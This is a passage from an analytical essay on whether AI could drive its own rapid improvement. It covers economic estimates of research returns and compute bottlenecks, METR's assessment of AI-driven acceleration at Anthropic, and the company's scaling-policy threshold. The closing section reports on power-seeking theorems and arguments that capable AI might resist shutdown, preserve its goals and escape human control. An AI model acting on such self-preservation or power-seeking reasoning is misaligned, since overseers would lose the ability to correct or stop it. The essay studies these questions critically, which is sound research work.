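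Measuring returns over a limited period also cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because returns may improve or worsen later. Ord considers a measured return above 1 to be limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Those figures would show whether the loop was getting shorter and how close it was to a minimum.

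### What the estimates of r are worth

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration once AI did all the research. But the 90% credible intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the third excludes fading progress.

Chan and colleagues then calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

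One of these numbers is odd. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles their output, which is the opposite of the duplicated effort that λ is supposed to capture. Most versions of the model don't allow λ to exceed 1. If λ were exactly 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. So the calculation doesn't depend much on the odd value, but it does depend on r, and Chan and colleagues give several reasons why r might be wrong:

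- Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area. That misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, or includes people whose work didn't, depending on where they draw the boundary.
- Computing power grew very quickly over the same period. Some software improvements pay off mainly in large training runs, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The estimates may therefore credit researchers with gains that depended on having more chips, which would make r too high for a company whose supply of chips is fixed.
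- The estimates use the efficiency of training, whereas the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run finished models.
- They mostly leave out improvements made after pretraining, and these could make the true r higher.

The second problem seems the most serious, because a software intelligence explosion by definition happens without more chips. Better data would help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask AI companies to publish how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. With those figures, outsiders could directly compare growth in research effort with growth in efficiency. They would also need to measure efficiency separately in small and large training runs to find out how much of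 the progress would have happened without extra chips.

### Could a million AI researchers share the same chips?

AI research involves experiments as well as ideas. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments. How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments, for instance by picking out the experiments most worth running.

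Economists measure how well thinking can substitute for computing power with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for scarce computing power, and an explosion still requires λ to exceed β. If σ is below 1, computing power caps research effort no matter how many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. This is hard to believe, because even a fixed team of humans would then eventually produce an explosion.

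Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years, and the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, which suggests that one can replace the other. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, well above 1.

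The second version of the analysis counts how many experiments close to the size of the best current model a company can run. As the largest models grew, each of these experiments needed more computing power and became more expensive relative to a researcher's salary. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

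One version therefore allows a software intelligence explosion and the other practically rules it out. Neither is strong evidence, because both use the same 27 company-years of data, much of it guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and it could make the second estimate badly wrong. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

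The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

More efficient software doesn't obviously remove the bottleneck in computing power. If a better algorithm halves the cost of training, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given size. But it can also train a model effectively twice as large, and then it needs larger experiments to learn anything about that model. Companies could avoid this by learning from small experiments what will work in large ones. Researchers can already do this to some extent, and AI might get much better at it. Companies have also had little reason to look for methods that work with few chips, since they could always buy more. They might look harder if a shortage of chips held them back.

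The most direct way to measure σ would be a randomised trial. A company could give some research teams more labour, others more computing power and others more of both, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the extra labour to save money. As a much cheaper substitute for the trial, they propose asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

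### Data and training time

Benthall argued that a system can't become much more intelligent without better data. The worry now is that text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, as Chan and colleagues note. Developers have partly worked around this with reinforcement learning, which works well when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics, programming and much of AI research. Feedback in fields such as biology is slower and more expensive.

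Self-improvement could accelerate AI progress unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the "broad" capabilities that most other work requires. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback loop to continue. A company might therefore end up with AI that is superhuman at programming but mediocre at running a business or negotiating a treaty. But a narrow system might also help to improve broad capabilities, for example by discovering a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

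It would help to measure how much training on tasks that a computer can check improves a model at tasks that nobody can check automatically. If the two abilities rise together, data is unlikely to be a serious bottleneck. It would also help to know what AI companies spend on data, because there are hardly any public estimates.

Training time is a separate constraint. A large run can take three months or more, but in the 17-month calculation the third doubling takes only 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. If every doubling needed its own three-month run, progress could never exceed one and a half times its current pace. To reach ten times the current pace with three-month runs, each run would have to improve efficiency about a hundredfold.

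Developers can get round this, too, by improving a finished model through further training and better tools, or by making training more efficient so that runs are shorter. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how much these methods can achieve, and that there is no direct evidence on how far time-consuming processes would slow progress. The generation times that Ord wants companies to report would help to settle this, especially if companies also reported how much of each improvement required a new training run.

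### Tasks that AI can't do yet

The equation with L = C × A assumes that AI does all the research. If people still had to do a tenth of it, Thorstad's tenfold ceiling would apply. That ceiling rises as people's share shrinks, to a hundredfold at 1% and a thousandfold at 0.1%. So how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks matters more than whether some tasks can't be automated at first.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this to a model with several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. The model also includes an economic loop, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, fully automating software research and just 5%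 of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough. That condition is very uncertain, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would hold back the rest. If Ord is right that an asymptote requires generation times to shrink to zero, real growth would also depart from the simulation before the six years are up, though it might be extremely fast first.

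Sustained acceleration is more likely if hardware improves as well as software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds of about 50% that better software alone would be enough to keep progress accelerating, about 65% for better chip technology alone and about 80% for producing more chips alone. These odds are judgements rather than calculations, and the two hardware feedback loops are slower than the software one.

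In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) describe a less explosive kind of progress. They compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. Suppose 100 improvements to a program remain undiscovered and an agent can find 40 of them. It soon finds nearly all 40. A second copy of the same agent would then add almost nothing, though a second human researcher would still find more. A stronger model can reach higher branches, so each new model produces a one-off jump in progress rather than a permanently faster rate.

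This fits what agents have done so far. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants have cut the time from 45 to 1.4 minutes. One human contributor developed a new training method that saved 21%, while two typical AI contributions saved about 1% each. Cunningham and colleagues describe another test on the same problem, in which agents made cheap progress at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

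If agents are like this, a million copies are worth far less than a million researchers, and the standard equation does not apply. It would apply again if agents became able to make every kind of discovery that people can. Until then, an explosion would depend on how many improvements lie just above each model's reach. In Cunningham and Shetty's terms, growth is explosive if each doubling of an agent's time horizon lets it add more than one further doubling to the next generation's. Researchers could test this by giving successive models the same optimisation problems and recording where each one's progress stops. If the gaps between those stopping points keep widening, an explosion is still possible.

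Even a successful burst of self-improvement may fade if AI can improve only part of the training process. Suppose that training has two stages that cost the same, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that stage ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, which is already 90% of the saving from making it free. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts" for reasons like this. We could tell a spurt from an explosion by recording which parts of the training process AI is improving and what share of the cost the other parts make up.

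### Whether today's feedback is strong enough

Most of these estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep speeding up without more people or chips. Their condition is that the product of three quantities is greater than 1.

The first is the return to research, which is r again, except that research effort now includes computing power as well as labour. They set this return at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year.

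The second is how much AI capability increases when software becomes more efficient. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one capability score.

The third figure is how much each extra point adds to research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculate from the other two figures that the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive.

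Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were probably overestimating, which would make the true figure lower.

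This is consistent with the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues describe. If AI research were fully automated, doubling software efficiency would double the research workforce. On the 9% estimate, doubling it today increases research effort by only a little over half a doubling. The gap comes from work that still depends on people and experiments, so it should narrow as AI takes over more of the research.

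The conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining seems reasonable, but different inputs could reverse it. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain for the whole development process. Using the tenfold figure and changing nothing else would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the current 9%. However, if AI companies now put far more AI labour into research than they did in 2024, research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold.

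The 9% is also an average over more than a year of models. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is probably rising, as it did between earlier generations, so the newest models may already add more than the average. In a note for METR, two of the economists who wrote the paper call its calibration "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

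Whether self-improvement compounds or fades depends on how much more each new model speeds up AI research than the previous one did, and this is the least known of the relevant quantities. A company could estimate it by randomly assigning similar research teams to use one of two successive models and comparing their progress. The trial would have to measure finished research, because an engineer who writes code four times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments. It would also have to be repeated with each new release, since the result for one pair of models is weak evidence about the next pair.

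## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

No AI company has published a randomised trial comparing successive models as research assistants. The nearest substitute is an outside inspection of Anthropic by METR, whose staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether its models were improving faster than before and, if so, whether AI was the reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that its own AI is probably the main cause.

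### What METR examined

METR's assessment lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

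The scores of unreleased models were especially useful because AI companies use new models internally before the public can, and never release some of them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, and another from 2022. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could place them on the same timeline as the released models by using the day on which most Anthropic employees got access.

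METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

The larger problem is that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The published version lacks key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can check some of the analysis of test scores but must trust METR's judgement on the rest.

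### How much faster the models are improving

The acceleration factor is the current pace of AI progress divided by its pace in an earlier period, which METR sets as March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main public measure of progress is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

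The confidence interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and what to assume about how difficulty varies across the test questions. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about difficulty gave factors from 1.1, which would leave hardly anything to explain, to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. But 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that almost every version of the analysis came out close to two. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the redacted evidence, is that the factor is about two, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Most, but not all, of the team agreed.

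When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, so some of its later gain was catching up with rivals. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's models look weaker by comparison than they are. Only the first explanation would make the doubling less impressive.

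A single large improvement could also make the whole trend line look steeper. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above the earlier trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it belonged to a new, larger class of model. If so, progress might slow again afterwards. Ord makes a similar objection to METR's estimate. According to 80,000 Hours, he argues that a much bigger training run usually brings a one-off jump, and that after allowing for it the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. This figure and the one based on other developers' models come from different calculations, so they do not confirm each other.

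The unreleased models are the best reply to Ord. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could show one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. But he argues that the later internal models don't fit this pattern, because they continue the steeper trend. Adding them raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model to METR's 1.9. METR also had internal figures on computing power and says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, cited by 80,000 Hours, adds that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may be true, but outsiders cannot assess the other reasons because Anthropic redacted them.

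Even an accurate AECI figure would not show how much faster AI is improving in general. The tests consist of well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with a right answer, and the best models are now close to the top score on many of the tests. The scores may exaggerate progress on less clearly defined work. They may also understate progress. METR points out that mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

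### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by about a fifth without AI's help. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The published argument that AI has contributed a lot to the acceleration has three main parts. METR rules out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. Other explanations, such as a hiring spree or a research breakthrough, could account for a burst of progress but explain less well why it has lasted a year. Finally, the acceleration started at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help.

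Staff accounts are consistent with this, with some exceptions. One researcher told METR that a single experiment used to take a day or two to set up, so people left some untried, and that with AI's help they now test far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that even Anthropic's employees, who were closest to the work, disagreed about how much of the speed-up AI had caused.

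So far AI has mostly helped people with their research, which is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense but not the strict one. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". The result also counts against the view that nothing important could happen before full automation. In an earlier review, from May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility that research could accelerate substantially while people were still doing some of it.

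### More code, more output and faster progress

Companies and journalists use several numbers to show that AI is speeding up AI research. They range from about 2 to 12, partly because they measure different things.

| Quantity | Figure for Anthropic | Compared with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person | 8 times, in the second quarter of 2026 | 2021–2024 | Counts lines, whatever they are worth |
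| Output per person | About 12 times, in October 2026 | The same people without AI | Quick guesses by staff about themselves |
| Growth in model capability | About 2 times, in October 2026 | March 2024 to October 2025 | Covers mainly tasks with clear answers |

Anthropic itself says that the eightfold rise in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. An agent can write longer code than a person would, or build tools that nobody would have bothered to make before. Research also includes choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that the figure is still useful evidence. If a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, all his economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree, and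 the assumption about the value of a line is doubtful for the reasons Anthropic gives.

The twelvefold figure for output per person comes from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, in which staff voted with emojis. METR treats it as very loose evidence. People struggle to estimate how long their work would have taken without a tool they use all day, and they may count tasks they would otherwise not have done. Their answers also depend on whether they are asked about speed or value. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools in the spring, the median participant reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

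A productivity claim also needs a precise meaning. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes one for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. The claim would be true if Anthropic were equally willing to keep its AI or to give it up and have its technical staff do everything, including meetings, reading and thinking, four times as fast. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely.

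Faster work does not speed up capability growth by the same factor. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Cotra starts from the fact that models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because better algorithms get more out of that power. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and that computing power still does. For total progress to double from two units to four, algorithms must contribute three units, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds of the total, their progress would have to be two and a half times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for doubts about the size of the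 speed-up and AI's share of it.

Cotra uses a simple model in which progress in algorithms depends equally on labour and experiments. In this model, doubling labour alone makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two), so making it two to three times as fast would require four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that AI's help is now equivalent to a tenfold increase in labour.

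She notes that this is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that staff report. But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because her answer depends heavily on how much labour matters. In her model, making algorithmic progress two and a half times as fast takes about six times the labour if labour and experiments matter equally, less than four times if labour has a weight of 70%, and about 21 times if it has a weight of 30%. The estimates from Whitfill and Wu show how little anyone knows about how much labour matters. Still, the calculation explains why a twofold speed-up in capability could require a much larger change in how researchers work, and why a twelvefold gain in personal output may produce far less than twelvefold progress.

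### What AI can do without a researcher

The companies also count research that AI does with less direction. The share of Anthropic's model research and development that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, so an independent check would be valuable.

Claude led a quarter of the work, which could explain only part of a large speed-up. Suppose that work used to take a quarter of everyone's time and now took none. If nothing else changed, research would go only about a third faster. Most of a larger gain would have to come from help with the other three-quarters, which fits what METR heard in its interviews.

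OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The company means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

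The results are worse when AI has to produce research that experts would accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The team repeated one of the two with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic has trained several stronger models since. Even so, the study suggests that an agent can run a whole project without being able to tell which findings are worth having.

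METR found the same weakness in later tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on longer and more open-ended tasks than METR had used before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives two examples, relayed from a report by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such judgements because it may take months to find out whether a choice of research direction was right.

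This is all consistent with METR's assessment of Anthropic. If one researcher can now test ten ideas in the time that one used to take, research may go much faster even though the AI is bad at choosing among them. But if people remain the only good judges of what to try, the time they take to decide could limit further acceleration.

Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) is a more direct challenge. He reads the scores of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with AI taking over the company's research. METR's data have since weakened the general argument that nothing had sped up, because they include models that outsiders could not have known about in September. But METR examined only Anthropic, so its data don't resolve the point about OpenAI.

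### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company should have in place as its models become more capable. The version in force since July 2026 includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra paraphrases it, the threshold has two parts:

1. Anthropic observes, or expects, overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate that it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
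2. The doubling is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

According to 80,000 Hours, the company plans to make its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development by the time it crosses this line. The policy treats a doubling as a warning that more dangerous systems could arrive sooner than expected, without assuming that the doubling is itself a catastrophe.

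In August 2026 Anthropic said in the public version of a risk report that it had not reached a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident about this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. Anthropic was even less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

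METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's Risk Report. It calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. "Less than two" is accurate for that number, but "about two" would have been far more informative to the public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

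This was the second time that METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk while faulting the reasoning. In its May review, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and answer options that were too coarse, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no".

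Cotra concludes from the November assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That is a natural reading, but two details make it less certain than the word "twice" suggests. The policy's baseline is the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If an earlier period was faster, the factor would be lower. Also, if AI accounts for only 80% of a doubling, it has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the baseline. A company looking for reasons to wait could cite either point, though the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause and also counts progress that Anthropic merely expects.

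Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the policy, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

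His argument is partly convincing, because a description of exactly which jobs AI does well would be useful to a competitor. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from secrecy, and it decides both what to redact and whether it has met its own threshold. McCandlish promised another report within weeks, with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, its position under the policy and new security measures. According to 80,000 Hours, the company has since stated in its share-offering documents that it has crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It said that it was still evaluating the implications.

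### Extrapolating from one doubling

If a better model speeds up research, and faster research produces the next model sooner, the rate of acceleration should rise. Cotra argues that naively extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. 80,000 Hours illustrates the idea with two years of progress happening in one year, the next two in six months, the next two in three months, and the next two in six weeks. In total, eight years of progress at the old pace would take less than two years.

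METR's result is compatible with an explosion but doesn't establish one. The test scores fit two straight lines, with the steeper one starting in October 2025. If progress stays on the steeper line, its pace will have doubled only once. In an explosion, the line would keep getting steeper, and a year of data with this much uncertainty isn't enough to tell whether that is happening. METR says some evidence suggests a further increase, and it can't rule out much faster progress in the next six months.

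If ideas get harder to find, as Cotra points out, AI's help must keep growing to hold progress at twice the old pace. A year at that pace would then suggest that AI's help has been growing quickly. Progress would also slow down again if the next few models added little to researchers' output.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR looked for possible bottlenecks and saw no evidence of major limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But METR's understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in this conclusion. Because Anthropic redacted the details, economists can't compare what METR saw with their own estimates.

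In *AI 2027*, overall progress doubles when research on algorithms goes three times as fast, which happens in January 2027. If METR's central estimate is right and AI caused nearly all of the doubling, Anthropic reached that point a few months earlier than in the story. At 1.4 times the old pace, it would be closer to the story's figure for early 2026. The comparison is approximate because *AI 2027* compares research with and without AI at the same moment, while METR compares two periods.

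Some well-informed people have changed their forecasts considerably. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and that the assessment makes him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris puts the chance that companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) also finds the main result significant, but stresses that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

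Generation times would help to test these forecasts. Anthropic's three latest unreleased models finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October. These close dates don't necessarily show that each model is quickly building the next, because a company can train several models at once. To estimate the generation time, outsiders would need to know when work on each model began and how much the previous model contributed to it.

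## Whether a more capable AI would seek independence

Faster progress leads to a takeover only if more capable systems tend to escape human control. People who expect a takeover argue that they would, because staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal. Some researchers have tried to prove this mathematically, and others have tested what models do when somebody threatens to switch them off.

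### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory of why optimal agents might tend to seek power. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent always takes the actions that collect the most reward.

Suppose such an agent must choose between two paths. One switches it off for good, and the other leads to a hallway with three rooms, any of which it can stay in for ever. If it cares about its average reward over an endless future, only the place where it ends up matters, so it accepts shutdown only when "off" has a higher reward than all three rooms. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four places in 24 ways. "Off" has the highest reward in six of them, and staying on is optimal in the other 18.

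The general proof uses the same kind of swap. For any reward function that favours shutdown, exchanging the rewards of "off" and one of the rooms gives a new function that favours staying on. Many environments allow such swaps. In Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards make it best not to run into a ghost straight away, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

Turner and colleagues define power as the reward an agent could expect to achieve, averaged over many possible reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off can expect 1/2. An agent that can choose among n rooms takes the best one, which is worth n/(n+1) on average, or 3/4 for three rooms.

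The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that cares only about its next step compares "off" with the hallway, and random rewards are equally likely to favour either. The theorems also assume that the agent sees its whole environment and acts perfectly, which no real system does. Even under these assumptions, Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which the path to more power is best for only a third of random reward functions.

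The most important assumption is that all rearrangements of the rewards count equally toward "most". Developers don't give them equal weight when choosing rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, and that the theorems don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### What random goals would lead to

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires might be drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks how it would behave if it were perfectly rational, and finds much weaker pressures than Bostrom described.

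Gallow begins by distinguishing what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing, which are easy to confuse. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* draws a similar distinction. An AI might likewise benefit from controlling every computer in the world but have better things to do than try to gain that control.

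Gallow's agent can also care about what it does along the way, and not only about where it ends up. An agent that loves calculating the digits of pi might not want to interrupt the calculation to conquer anybody. If its desires are random, it is exactly as likely to prefer any one action to another as the reverse. With three or more actions to choose from, some can still be likelier favourites than others, and Gallow finds three such biases:

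- The agent leans towards actions whose results are more predictable. In one of his illustrations with three actions, the probabilities of choosing them are 38%, 33% and 29%.
- It leans towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them and certainly take the first prize. Keeping them gives it the better of two outcomes, and changing them gives it only one. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three.
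- It leans towards actions that offer more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait for nine others, today's is its favourite only one time in ten.

The last of these is close to what Turner and colleagues proved, but it doesn't amount to a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if the agent survives. More of the possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. The biases can also conflict. In a reply to critics, Gallow wrote that some early actions allow more plans but make the future less predictable, and that he has "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

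The weak point in Gallow's argument is that it assigns an agent's desires at random to each possible world separately, so an agent might love a world with a million paperclips and hate a world with a million and one. Under most goals that people would recognise as goals, similar worlds have similar value, and an agent that simply wants more of something would find resources useful almost everywhere. Gallow replies that anyone who rejects his probability distribution should say which one to use instead. That is a fair demand, but mathematics alone can't meet it, because the right distribution depends on what training does to a system.

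Gallow calls the bias towards keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but even this is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. But an agent might protect its goals anyway.

### From random goals to trained ones

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the theorems to systems that learn. They assume that training determines how a system behaves in situations it has met but doesn't constrain its goals in any others. The swapping argument therefore applies again in a new situation, and most goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown.

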